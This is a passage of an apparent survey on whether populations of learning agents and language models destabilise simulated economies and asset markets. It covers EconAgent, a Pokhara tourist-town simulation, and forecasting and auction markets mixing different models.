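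Yang and colleagues' method for solving household models also has built-in safeguards. At every step, the program finds the price that balances supply and demand, even if the households' current policies are poor. Training ends when the largest change in any part of the policy falls below a set tolerance. The program also needs a reasonable first guess, under which households buy fewer bonds when bonds cost more. These safeguards make sense for a method of calculation, but real markets don't start from a guess chosen by a researcher.

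### Why convergence in training is not enough

A population of agents can converge in training, reach a true equilibrium and still be unstable once deployed. For example, suppose a researcher trains the farmers from the previous section, in the market where α is −2, to forecast the average of all past prices. This training leads them to the equilibrium. Every forecast is then correct, so no farmer could do better with a different one, and the market passes Curry and colleagues' test perfectly.

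Suppose a bad harvest raises the price by 1. If the researcher has frozen the farmers' forecasts, the price returns to equilibrium the following year. If the farmers instead keep learning quickly, the deviation doubles in size every year. The two markets have the same equilibrium and the same farmers with the same goals, and differ only in whether the farmers keep learning after training.

A population of agents is in equilibrium if no agent would gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Its stability depends on what happens after a disturbance, when many agents may change their policies at once and at different speeds. Training one type of agent at a time helps to find an equilibrium because the other types' policies stay fixed, but it therefore can't show how the agents would cope when several types change at once.

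Researchers also tend to adjust a training method until it works. If the economy shuts down during a run, a researcher looking for an equilibrium can reasonably discard that run and try a lower learning rate. A test of whether a population of AI agents is stable would need to count it, because it shows that these agents can make an economy collapse, at least while they are learning together. But collapses in training often begin with random experiments that fully trained agents would no longer make, so a population that is hard to train might be quite stable once its policies are fixed.

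The choice of training method can also affect how the finished agents behave. Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024), in *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*, compared two methods in a small economy with two households, two firms, a central bank and a government. They built it on ABIDES, a program that researchers use mostly to simulate financial markets. With independent learning, all the agents train at the same time. The alternative, called policy space response oracles, builds up a list of policies for each type of agent:

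1. Train one type of agent against fixed policies for all the others, and add the result to its list. Do the same for every type.
2. Simulate the combinations of listed policies to see how well each agent does in each one.
3. Find an equilibrium among the listed policies, which may involve choosing between several of them at random.
4. Use that equilibrium as the fixed policies for the next round.

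After eight rounds, Dwarakanath and colleagues measured each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by switching to a policy produced by either method. Regret was low for both methods and almost zero for the step-by-step one. This supports the claim that the step-by-step method gets closer to an equilibrium, although the comparison covers only policies that the two methods found.

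Inflation averaged 2%, the central bank's target, under both training methods, but the independently trained economy had some quarters of very high inflation, while the other kept inflation under control. The agents had the same goals, information and possible actions in both economies, and their policies were fixed during the test. Knowing who is in a population and what they want may therefore not be enough to predict its stability, because the same kinds of agents with the same goals can behave differently if their developers trained them differently.

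## What happens when language models run a whole simulated economy?

The learning firms in the Assenza economy had 125,000 simulated years of training before testing. A large language model can play a household without such training because it has already learned from a great deal of text about how people earn and spend. *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) is an early macroeconomic simulation built on this idea, and several later systems copy its design.

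GPT-3.5 plays all 100 households in the economy for 20 simulated years. Each month the program gives the model a household's name, age, job, wage offer, taxes and savings, along with the price of goods and the interest rate. The model replies with two numbers between 0 and 1: the household's willingness to work that month, which the program uses as the probability that it works, and the share of its money it wants to spend. Every quarter the model also writes a short reflection on the economy, which informs its later decisions.

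Fixed formulas determine the rest of the economy. A household that works produces 168 units of goods, one for each hour. If households want more goods than there are in stock, prices and wages rise by random amounts, up to limits that depend on the shortage. For example, if they want 120 units and the stock is 100, the price rises by up to 1.7% and wages by up to 0.8%. The government taxes income at the US federal rates of 2018 and shares out the revenue equally. A bank resets the interest rate once a year in response to inflation and unemployment.

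The model has no firms, so nobody can lose a job because an employer cut production. A household counts as unemployed if it didn't work that month. A slump therefore can't spread through layoffs the way it does in the Assenza economy.

With language models as the agents, inflation stayed between −5% and 5% after the third year, and unemployment was mostly between 2% and 12%. When Li and colleagues ran the same economy with hand-written rules from older models, inflation sometimes passed 20%. With reinforcement learners, unemployment was about 46%. The hand-written rules were at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because they came from more complex economies, where they had worked better.

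The simulation also reproduced two well-known regularities. Wages tended to rise more slowly when unemployment was high (the Phillips curve), with a correlation of −0.619, and output tended to grow more slowly when unemployment rose (Okun's law), with a correlation of −0.918.

### Which regularities count as evidence?

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) showed that one of these results, Okun's law, is not evidence about how the households behave. Output in this economy depends almost entirely on how many households work, so it has to fall when more of them stay at home. Itkin replaced the work decisions with coin tosses and got a correlation of −0.998, stronger than the language model's.

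The Phillips curve depends on behaviour. To study it cheaply, Itkin gave EconAgent's household descriptions to a DeepSeek model, fitted a 12-parameter formula to its answers, and ran the formula in a copy of the economy. The table shows the correlations between unemployment and wage growth. The stronger wording describes the same inflation figure more dramatically.

| | Plain wording | Stronger wording |
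|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| Model reasons first | −0.73 | −0.66 |

Related models that reasoned first gave correlations of −0.78 and −0.84 between wages and unemployment. A developer who turned on reasoning to get better answers from each household would therefore also change how wages and unemployment move together. With a short prompt, the correlation strengthened from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500, as random differences between households averaged out. These figures come from a formula that imitates the models, so a population of actual models might behave somewhat differently.

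Even when a regularity does depend on behaviour, it may not be clear which behaviour causes it. Li and colleagues attribute their Phillips curve to households that spend less when unemployment is high. In Itkin's tests, changes in spending alone could produce a correlation of only about −0.43. The correlation reached −0.62 only if households became more willing to work when prices were rising.

### What the newer systems add

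Later systems give language models more of the economy to run. In *SimCity* (2025), the models play households, firms, the central bank and the government. In the economy behind *AgentEconomist* (2026), they decide on work and prices. *SimCity* reproduces a checklist of macroeconomic regularities, but its developers haven't calibrated it to real data.

In *EconAI*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added a longer memory and a measure of economic mood. A household in a bad mood spends less and works more. Each new mood score is 80 to 95% the old score and 5 to 20% the model's latest assessment, which amounts to a constant gain of 0.05 to 0.2. The slow learners that steadied the wheat market used the same kind of formula. Liu and colleagues treat the smoother inflation and unemployment as a sign of realism, but some of the smoothness probably comes from this formula.

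When Li and colleagues removed the personal profiles and realistic descriptions of the economy, unemployment and inflation fluctuated much less, and they called the result "too stable."

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware LLM-Driven Generative System*, tried to measure realism directly. Their system, SAMAS, combines the language model's knowledge of past crises with each agent's recent experiences, which fade over time. Their two scores are volatility realism, which measures how closely the statistical properties of simulated output and prices resemble real ones, and the turning-point hit rate, which measures how well the simulation captures the timing of booms and recessions.

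SAMAS scores 81.5% for volatility realism, compared with 75.8% for a simpler language-model system, 71.2% for reinforcement learners and 51.8% for simple rules. Its hit rate is 70.9% with yearly steps, 64.8% with monthly steps and 42.5% with daily steps. Chen and Chen give no formula for either score, so it is hard to judge these results. A language model trained on text about 2008 might also reproduce the timing of the crisis from that text, without the simulated economy producing one. The same doubt applies to a test by Li and colleagues, in which unemployment jumped after the simulated households were told about the COVID-19 emergency, because GPT-3.5's training data probably included reports of the real jump.

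Another problem with long simulations is that the agents grow alike. To reduce computation, many systems repeatedly condense each agent's history into a summary, which loses the details that made the agents different. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation*, measured the effective number of distinct behaviours as a share of the population. In a system that relies on summaries, this share was 28.5% over 50 steps and 18.5% over 200. They argue that the loss weakens booms and crises, which often start with a few agents in unusual trouble, such as households with average wages and large debts. A long simulation might therefore become calmer because its agents have grown alike, even if the economy it represents would not.

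Increasing the number of agents fivefold raised the volatility realism of SAMAS only from 81.8% to 82.0%, and lowered its diversity from 43.2% to 33.3%. To address this, Chen, Chen and Karray give each agent a few numbers that track its attitude to losses and risk, and update them at every step. This kept diversity at 56.9% with 500 agents. Their diversity measure favours this method, however, because half of it compares those same numbers.

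### A town with a tourist boom

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about how money moves between language-model agents. The researchers simulated the lakeside district of Pokhara, a tourist town in Nepal, with 100 agents and 762 businesses. The agents work shifts, buy food, talk and move around the town. Some own businesses and can set prices and pay wages. The software records every transaction, and the agents' balances matched the total at every recorded hour of all 91 runs. Money enters only through tourists and government grants, so the researchers could follow it exactly.

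They varied only the number of tourists. The table compares two-week runs with few and many arrivals, with amounts in Nepalese rupees.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Tourist spending | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that traded | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per trading business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
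| Wages | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |

Revenue rose about 4.6-fold because 1.50 times as many businesses made a sale and each of these took in, on average, 3.07 times as much.

Almost none of the extra money reached workers. Revenue rose by about 1,048,000 rupees, while wages rose by about 7,000, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Wages' share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Owners changed the prices of only about 12 of the 3,981 menu items (0.3%), however many tourists came.

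The tourists' money didn't lead residents to spend more either. Subtracting tourist spending from revenue leaves about 202,000 rupees with few tourists and 203,000 with many. Revenue rose by much less than the twelvefold increase in tourists because a large part of it came from residents, whose spending stayed about the same.

### A windfall that nobody spends

A day into the run, Regmi and colleagues also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen days later, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money. They spent about 200 rupees more than other agents, or 4% of the grant, which is again too little to distinguish from zero. People typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall.

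The difference matters because one household's spending can become another's income. If all of it does, and every household spends the same share of what it receives, a grant of 5,000 rupees leads to total spending of about 208 rupees when the share is 4%, 1,250 when it is 20%, and 5,000 when it is 50%. In a human economy, a grant or a loss of income can therefore affect many people beyond the household that first receives or loses the money, while among these agents the effect stays almost entirely with that household.

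The comparison with people is imperfect because estimates for people often cover about three months, while this experiment ended less than two weeks after the grant. If the agents had kept spending at the rate of the last ten days, they would have spent about a quarter of the money after three months. This is a rough extrapolation from a small effect, but it suggests that the agents may have been spending the money slowly rather than holding on to it permanently.

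### Why this kind of stability is unhelpful

The town's economy is steady because its agents seldom react to what happens in it. It would therefore pass a test that checks only for crashes or volatile wages and prices, as would the stagnant economy in the first section's table. Workers benefit somewhat, since their wages were no lower when tourists were scarce, but they also gained nothing from a tourist boom. Owners apparently saw no reason to raise prices or pay staff more when their restaurants were full.

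Such a result is also weak evidence of how the agents would behave if they did react. The feedback loops behind the cycles and crashes in earlier sections were hardly operating in the town, where only about 18 of some 28,000 actions per run were price changes. A new model or a different prompt could make owners more active, and the earlier calm would then give little reason to expect the town to stay stable. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good, but they haven't tested this.

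The results also don't show how much of the price stability comes from the agents, because the menus came with preset prices that owners had to decide to change. Real restaurants don't reprice their menus every day either, so the wage and spending results are probably better evidence of a problem than the price result.

### Two weeks or six months

Studies of language-model societies usually simulate only a week or two. Over two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth in the town looked frozen. The correlation between agents' starting and final ranks was 0.964, where 1 means that nobody changed place. In longer runs, the agents moved around much more:

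| Length | Runs | Rank correlation | Agents who changed wealth group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% |

The wealth groups are fifths of the population, so if ranks at the end were random, 80% of agents would have changed group.

The two-week result is less surprising when wages are compared with wealth. Agents earned an average of about 2,600 rupees in wages over that time, while median wealth was about 24,000. Most agents couldn't have gained or lost enough to move far in the wealth ranking, and people in their position wouldn't have either.

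The results of a long run can't simply be extrapolated from a short one. If ranks had kept changing at the two-week rate, the correlation would have been roughly 0.80 after 12 weeks and 0.62 after 26, but they changed more slowly. In the only 26-week run, inequality rose slightly in the first two weeks, fell until about week ten, and then levelled off. The path of a single run may not be typical, but every 12-week run showed more movement than every two-week run.

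### The model mattered more than its memory

Most of the runs used a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Regmi and colleagues repeated nine of them with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from OpenAI, and kept the town, the tools and the seeds the same. All eight outcomes they compared changed, each in the same direction in all nine pairs of runs. For any one outcome, that would happen by chance about once in 256 tries. Median wealth fell by 23%, inequality rose by 6%, and the share of agents who changed wealth group rose by 62%.

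Some of this may be due more to trouble using the software than to different economic judgement. Economic actions failed more than twice as often with gpt-oss-20b, and the researchers had to adjust their system before the model could use the tools reliably. The cause may not matter much for a stability test, since an agent that botches its purchases affects the businesses around it either way.

Removing the agents' ability to store, search and reflect on memories had no detectable effect on any economic outcome. But with only six pairs of runs, an effect could count as significant only if it went in the same direction in all six, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

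Other studies found that memory does matter. When Liu and colleagues removed it from their economy, unemployment fluctuated sharply. When Li and colleagues removed the quarterly reflections, inflation came close to 15% in the early years. This may be because wages and prices in those economies respond to the agents' decisions every month, so the agents have changes to remember. In the town, prices stayed almost the same, so remembering them would have been of little use.

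The software around the language model can also change the aggregate results. Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 households, a shop and a pizza restaurant for nine days in *EconSimulacra*. With all four language models they tried, restaurant sales rose with the number of posts about pizza and then levelled off, as in real data. Sales no longer levelled off when the researchers stopped converting the agents' experiences into stress scores for things like hunger, fatigue and crowding.

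The town study has other limits. Its main comparisons use nine seeds instead of the planned 30. It covers one town and two models; a third model couldn't use the tools well enough to complete a run.

### Has anyone mixed the models?

As of late 2026, no study of a whole economy appears to have put different language models into the same population. Regmi and colleagues gave each model its own town. Hashimoto and colleagues also ran each model separately, as did Chen and Chen. *Shachi* (2025) put various models into EconAgent's economy one at a time and found that output, unemployment, inflation and inequality developed differently with each model.

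Running each model separately shows that models differ but not how a mixture would behave, as with the naive farmers in the wheat market. One model's agents might hoard money and so dampen the overreactions of another's, or their hoarding might deprive the other agents of customers.

*A Multi-LLM-Agent-Based Framework for Economic and Public Policy Analysis* (2025), by Hao and Xie, comes closer to simulating a mixed population because it uses different models to represent different kinds of people. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic research, this makes it possible to simulate how income groups respond to taxes. But the models' basic task is to divide spending between two periods, which is much simpler than working and trading for months in a shared economy.

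Emergence AI's *Emergence World* put several models into one simulated town, where agents must take certain actions to get the energy they need to survive. The company also ran four towns with one model each. DigiconAsia reports seven deaths and 352 crimes in the mixed town. All the agents in the GPT-5 Mini town died within a week, and the Grok 4.1 Fast town collapsed within four days. Everyone in the Gemini 3 Flash town survived, but it had 683 crimes. The mixed town therefore did worse than some single-model towns and better than others.

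Emergence AI ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern, but its published figures come from a single run of each town. It also tried only one mixture, and its results concern survival, crime and voting more than output or jobs. Researchers have studied mixtures more systematically in simulated asset markets, where each agent has fewer decisions to make and bubbles are easy to measure.

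## Does mixing different language models make a simulated asset market more stable?

Mixing language models can stabilize a market in which one of them would cause bubbles on its own, but it can also cause bubbles in a market where most of the models would be stable on their own. Saxena and colleagues found this when they replaced the people in the 2008 six-forecaster market with language models. They first ran markets with six copies of one model and then combined different models, so we can compare how a mixture behaves with how its models behave alone.

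### Fifteen models, one at a time

The models had almost the same instructions as the human participants. In each of 50 periods, each forecaster received past prices, its own past forecasts and its last two replies, then wrote a short justification and forecast a price. A run counted as a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental price of 60, for at least three periods in a row.

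The table compares ten of the 15 models with the human groups. Overpricing is the gap between the price and 60, divided by 60. A forecaster counts as biased if a statistical test shows that its forecasts were systematically off.

| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average overpricing | Peak overpricing | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to lose half | Biased forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
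| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 6.17 | 14.21 | 7.5 | 13.7 | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 6.08 | 14.90 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 3.25 | 14.32 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 75% |
| Humans | 6 | 83% | 2.40 | 12.16 | 15.6 | 3.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 2.12 | 6.13 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 40% |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 1.42 | 12.50 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 0.26 | 0.58 | – | – | 100% |
| R1-Llama | 19 | 0% | 0.02 | 0.12 | – | – | 87% |
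| Gemma | 18 | 0% | −0.04 | 0.01 | – | – | 94% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.02 | – | – | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – | 0% |

Five models formed bubbles. Seven others (GPT-4o Mini, R1-Llama, Gemma and four not shown) never did, but at least 79% of their forecasters were biased, so understanding of the market doesn't explain the lack of bubbles. Only GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed at or very near 60.

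Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results overall, although its bubbles formed more than twice as fast and took much longer to deflate. o3's bubbles were of a different kind, because the price provably grew faster in only one of its six runs than the 5% per period that rational expectations allow.

Saxena and colleagues investigated why some models form bubbles by showing each one the same gently accelerating price history and asking for a forecast. The models that formed bubbles tended to forecast steep rises and to have middling scores on mathematics and science tests. Weaker models didn't use extrapolation methods sophisticated enough to create bubbles, such as projecting percentage growth, while the strongest generally worked out that the stock was worth 60.

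Reasoning can cause bubbles. Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning switched on and in none of the 40 runs with it switched off.

### Six different models in one market

Every model except Qwen3-32B either always formed bubbles or never did. Copies of a model often predicted different next prices, but these differences didn't change the overall result from run to run.

Saxena and colleagues then gave each of the six places to a different model. Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think always form bubbles on their own, R1-Llama and Gemma are biased but calm, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini forecast close to 60. The researchers ran this market 50 times, changing only the seed, and sorted the runs by the standard deviation of the price in each half:

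| Outcome | Standard deviation of the price | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble, early volatility | Above 100 in the first half only | 30% |
| Bubble, late volatility | Above 100 in the second half only | 12% |
| Bubble, persistent volatility | Above 100 in both halves | 10% |
| No bubble, low volatility | Below 20 in both halves | 30% |
| No bubble, some volatility | All other runs without a bubble | 18% |

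Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50 mixed-market runs, although only two of the six models produce them in single-model markets. Averaging the six single-model results would give bubbles in a third of runs. The mixed market was more stable than one with only Qwen3-14B and less stable than one with only Gemini-3-Flash, but less predictable than either.

In six runs, the large price swings came only in the second half. A test that stopped after 25 periods would probably have classed these markets as fairly calm.

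The variety of outcomes doesn't seem to depend on a high temperature, which makes a model's replies more random. Bubbles formed in 55% of 20 runs at a temperature of 0.3 and 41% of 17 runs at 0.7, compared with 52% at the usual setting of 1. None of the bubbles at the lower settings came late, so late bubbles may require extra randomness.

The pricing formula shows that the calm models must sometimes have joined in. Suppose Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60 while the other four forecast 1,000, the highest forecast allowed. The average would have been 4,120/6, or about 687, and the price

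(687 + 3) / 1.05 ≈ 657

Saxena and colleagues give this limit as 654.5 and report that actual prices went well above it, so at least one of the two models must have abandoned 60. If only one had, the limit would have been about 806, so a price above that would mean that both had abandoned it.

Bubbles would also have been much harder to sustain if neither had changed its forecast. With two forecasts fixed at 60, the other four forecasters would have to expect the gap between the price and 60 to grow by about 57%, instead of the usual 5%, to keep it the same size.

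In the earlier laboratory experiment, fundamentalist robots prevented long-lasting bubbles while making up at most 26% of the market. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini made up a third of the market here, but unlike the robots, they could change their forecasts. A model that behaves like a fundamentalist in a market of its own copies may not do so among trend followers.

This evidence comes from only one mixture. Saxena and colleagues conclude that some mixed markets have variable outcomes, but leave open which ones do. In their other mixed experiment, five of the six forecasters were copies of Qwen3-14B, and the markets formed bubbles every time.

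### A newcomer among trend followers

That experiment tested how one model adapts to a group of others. The sixth forecaster was either Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini. Each started by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend, much as people do in the heuristic switching model.

They made the switch in different ways. GPT-5 Mini first blended the trend with the fundamental price and only later relied on the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash soon began basing its forecasts on what it expected the other forecasters to predict. It sometimes cited the pricing formula, which it hadn't been given, so it may have recognised the experiment and gained an advantage from that.

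| | Six Qwen3-14B | Five Qwen3-14B, one Gemini-3-Flash | Five Qwen3-14B, one GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's points per period | – | 535.5 | 320.1 |
| Points per Qwen3-14B forecaster | – | 387.9 | 405.8 |
| Periods to reach the peak | 6.6 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Periods to lose half | 8.6 | 5.9 | 9.2 |

Gemini-3-Flash earned more and made the bubbles sharper, mainly by shortening the crash by about a third compared with the all-Qwen market. GPT-5 Mini dampened the bubbles, mainly by slowing the rise.

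A forecaster that adapts to earn more can make prices more volatile, because it is rewarded only for accuracy but its forecast also moves the price. Suppose the five Qwen forecasters predict 200. If the newcomer predicts 60, the price is 171, so the newcomer misses by 111 and earns nothing. If it predicts 192, the price is also 192 and its forecast is exactly right, but the higher forecast does less to hold down the bubble.

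The same thing happens when the price falls. Suppose the price has been 800 and the five now predict 500. If a slow newcomer still predicts 800, the price will be 527. If the newcomer anticipates the fall and predicts 475, the price will drop further, to exactly 475. A forecaster that quickly works out what the others will do can therefore steepen both the rise and the crash.

The six forecasters together earned about 2,475 points a period when the market included Gemini-3-Flash, compared with 2,349 when it included GPT-5 Mini. Earnings were therefore slightly higher in the Gemini market, which had the sharper bubbles. Neither newcomer forecast well by the standard of rational expectations. A newcomer with rational expectations would have anticipated the Qwen forecasters almost perfectly and earned close to 1,300 points.

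Unlike fundamentalists in the Brock–Hommes model, nobody in this market can make money by betting against a bubble. Experiments in which the language models trade are therefore an important check.

### Mixtures in an auction

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a simulated asset market experiment with 14 language models. Each agent starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% a period, and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 20 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so the fundamental price is 14 throughout.

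Each period, the agents forecast prices and submit orders to buy or sell. A program then picks the price at which the most shares can change hands. Agents can't borrow money or sell shares they don't have, but an agent that thinks the stock is overpriced can sell its shares and earn interest on the cash.

The agents' instructions gave the fundamental price as exactly 14, yet some models still formed large bubbles. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the price and 14. The single-model markets had 20 agents, and the mixed markets had 12 from each of two models.

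| Model | Alone | Mixed with another model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 106.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 21.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.3 | 29.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.6 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 2.0 |

An error of 113.8 corresponds to a typical gap of about 10.7, which puts the price near 25 if the stock is overpriced. At that price, the average dividend yields 2.8%, well below the interest on cash, and the final payment is only 14, so buying makes sense only for an agent that expects to resell at a higher price.

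Many agents seem to have known this. Ouyang and Sui had another language model score the agents' notes for 20 patterns of reasoning. One of these, planning to resell at a higher price, became much more common when the price was above 14. The agents also extrapolated from recent returns in their forecasts, and acted on those forecasts more consistently than human investors typically do.

Two versions of a model from the same company can behave very differently. Llama 3.1 produced the largest errors of all 14 models, while Llama 3.3 priced the stock almost perfectly. A model update could therefore change how a market behaves even if its traders kept the same suppliers.

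Some mixed markets had pricing errors between those of the two models they combined. The market that combined DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o Mini, for example, had a much smaller error than the market with GPT-4o Mini alone. Other mixed markets were about as mispriced as a market with only the more bubble-prone model, which suggests that speculative agents can draw calmer ones into a bubble.

Ouyang and Sui report the mixed results by model, not by pair, so the table doesn't show how much each partner helped. Llama 3.1 had the largest error on its own, so every possible partner was more stable. But replacing half its agents reduced its average error by only 12%, while GPT-4o Mini's fell by half. The share of bubble-prone agents is therefore not enough to predict how much a mixture will stabilize the market.

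Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a different kind of market, in which four sellers compete on price. The simulations used four different models, with 20 runs of each mixture. Two sellers using a small GPT model were enough to stop any market from settling, while mixtures of the other three models settled as reliably as single-model markets did. Mixing therefore neither created nor reduced the instability in Lee's markets. Some markets settled at prices well above the competitive level, so stability wasn't always good for customers.

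Counting agents may also misrepresent a market's composition, because some agents trade more often than others. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, built markets with five agents from each of three model families. They announced layoffs at a company, either as plain facts or with explanatory text. Adding the explanation raised the Mistral agents' share of subsequent orders from 17.5% to 57.4%, although they made up a third of the agents in both cases. In the six-forecaster market, by contrast, every agent has equal weight in every period.

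### Prompts that calm or inflate a market

Ouyang and Sui also tested whether instructions could change the size of the bubbles. For each of the 20 patterns of reasoning, they wrote one prompt to encourage it and another to discourage it, and gave each prompt to every agent in a market. The table shows five of the patterns. The figures appear to be average prices, because Ouyang and Sui's table has one benchmark of 16.96 for all 20 patterns and its caption refers to effects on the market, although their text describes the figures as scores for reasoning. A dash means that the difference from the benchmark is not statistically significant.

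| Pattern of reasoning | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| "This time is different" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Chasing momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | – | 14.73 |
| Fear of losses | 14.09 | – |

If these figures are prices, discouraging extrapolation cut overpricing by three-quarters, from 2.96 to 0.73. Telling agents that this time is different nearly tripled the overpricing. However, only nine of the 20 discouraging prompts lowered the price significantly.

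Encouraging fear of losses also brought the price close to 14. This fear, which economists usually treat as a bias, made agents less willing to overpay. Making each agent less biased therefore does not always make the market more stable.

Prompts can create bubbles in the forecasting market too. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B never formed a bubble under the normal instructions. When Saxena and colleagues encouraged it to consider quadratic or exponential trends, it formed one in 52% of 40 runs.

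Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions in commercial trading agents. Their experiment supports this only for markets where every agent follows the instructions, and it doesn't show how many must do so. In a market like the six-forecaster one, an agent told to stick to the fundamental price would also earn nothing during a bubble, so its owner would want to remove the instruction. Owners would have less reason to do this in the auction, where a cautious agent can sell its shares at a high price and keep the money.

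They also point out that many commercial trading systems use reinforcement learning or specially trained models, which a prompt may not be able to control. Their simulated markets contained no human traders, who might react differently to the same bubble.

### Why earlier experiments looked calmer

Evidence from 2025 seemed to suggest that language models would calm markets. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used the auction that Ouyang and Sui later adapted, but with 30 periods. They tested six models in markets of 20 identical agents and ran 19 markets with people for comparison. The mean squared error was 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.79 for GPT-4o and 26.4 for GPT-3.5, the highest of the six models. The error for the average human price was 429.8.

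Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the models with. Even the 113.8 that Ouyang and Sui measured for Llama 3.1 is far below the human figure. Markets of language models can therefore be much more stable than human markets in this kind of auction and still form substantial bubbles. The comparison is rough, because Ouyang and Sui's markets were shorter and they ran no human markets.

Henning and colleagues also ran three mixed markets, each with four agents from each of the six models. Prices stayed near the fundamental value in two markets and formed a clear bubble in the third. The researchers concluded that the models generally converge on a rational price, but three runs are too few to show how often this happens. If bubbles formed in half of all runs, as they did in Saxena and colleagues' mixture, three runs would have a 50% chance of producing at most one bubble.

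The choice of models doesn't explain all the differences between experiments. Ouyang and Sui's errors for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are about 35 times those that Henning and colleagues found, even though Ouyang and Sui's instructions stated the fundamental price. The experiments also differed in length and prompt wording, either of which could explain the gap. Each result is evidence about a model in a particular setting, so it would be risky to label the model itself as calm or bubble-prone.

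In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in forecasting markets with positive or negative feedback. Each market used six copies of the same model. Under negative feedback, GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in 10 to 15 periods, nearly as fast as people, while GPT-3.5 took about 25. Under positive feedback, the price settled slightly above 60 with GPT-4, but with GPT-3.5 it made large, slow swings that resembled bubbles.

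GPT-4 converged when its memory held its last three or five replies, but not when it held only the latest one. The models used a narrower range of forecasting rules than people did.

One of GPT-3.5's bubbles ended after a forecaster wrote that it expected the price to keep rising but gave a number 2.5 lower than its previous forecast, probably because of the randomness in the model's replies. This stopped the rise, and the other forecasters gradually lowered their forecasts as the price fell.

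These markets were also easier to keep stable than the one Saxena and colleagues used. The forecasters of 2025 predicted the price one period after the last one they had seen, while those of 2026 had to predict two periods ahead. If the price has just risen by 1, someone who extends the trend in a straight line adds 1 to the last price in the first case and 2 in the second. Since the limit for stability is 1.05 times the last change, the same habit is safe in one design and explosive in the other. Starting from prices of 61 and 62, the next five prices are:

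| Forecast | Next five prices |
|---|---|
| One period ahead | 62.9, 63.5, 64.0, 64.3, 64.3 |
| Two periods ahead | 63.8, 67.1, 73.0, 83.5, 102.6 |

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also told their forecasters whether the feedback was positive or negative, which may have helped the forecasters understand the market. They used older models without a separate reasoning mode. With Qwen3-14B, whether that mode was on determined whether the market stayed calm or formed bubbles.

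More recent work has not settled whether language models generally make markets more stable. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers can make offers, markets of language models converged less well on the competitive price than markets of people. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), however, prices followed the fundamental value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random.

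## Can different AI models still fail together?

The bubbles in mixed markets arose from interaction among the forecasters, without any news. Different models can also fail together by making the same mistake about the same news, so mixing them helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

### Why more agents don't always help

Suppose N agents each make an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 their errors are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they are identical. To find the variance of the average error, add up the variances of the N agents and the covariances of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, then divide by N²:

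variance of the average = (Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N²

= (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero but ρσ² stays the same, so adding agents can't reduce the variance below ρσ².

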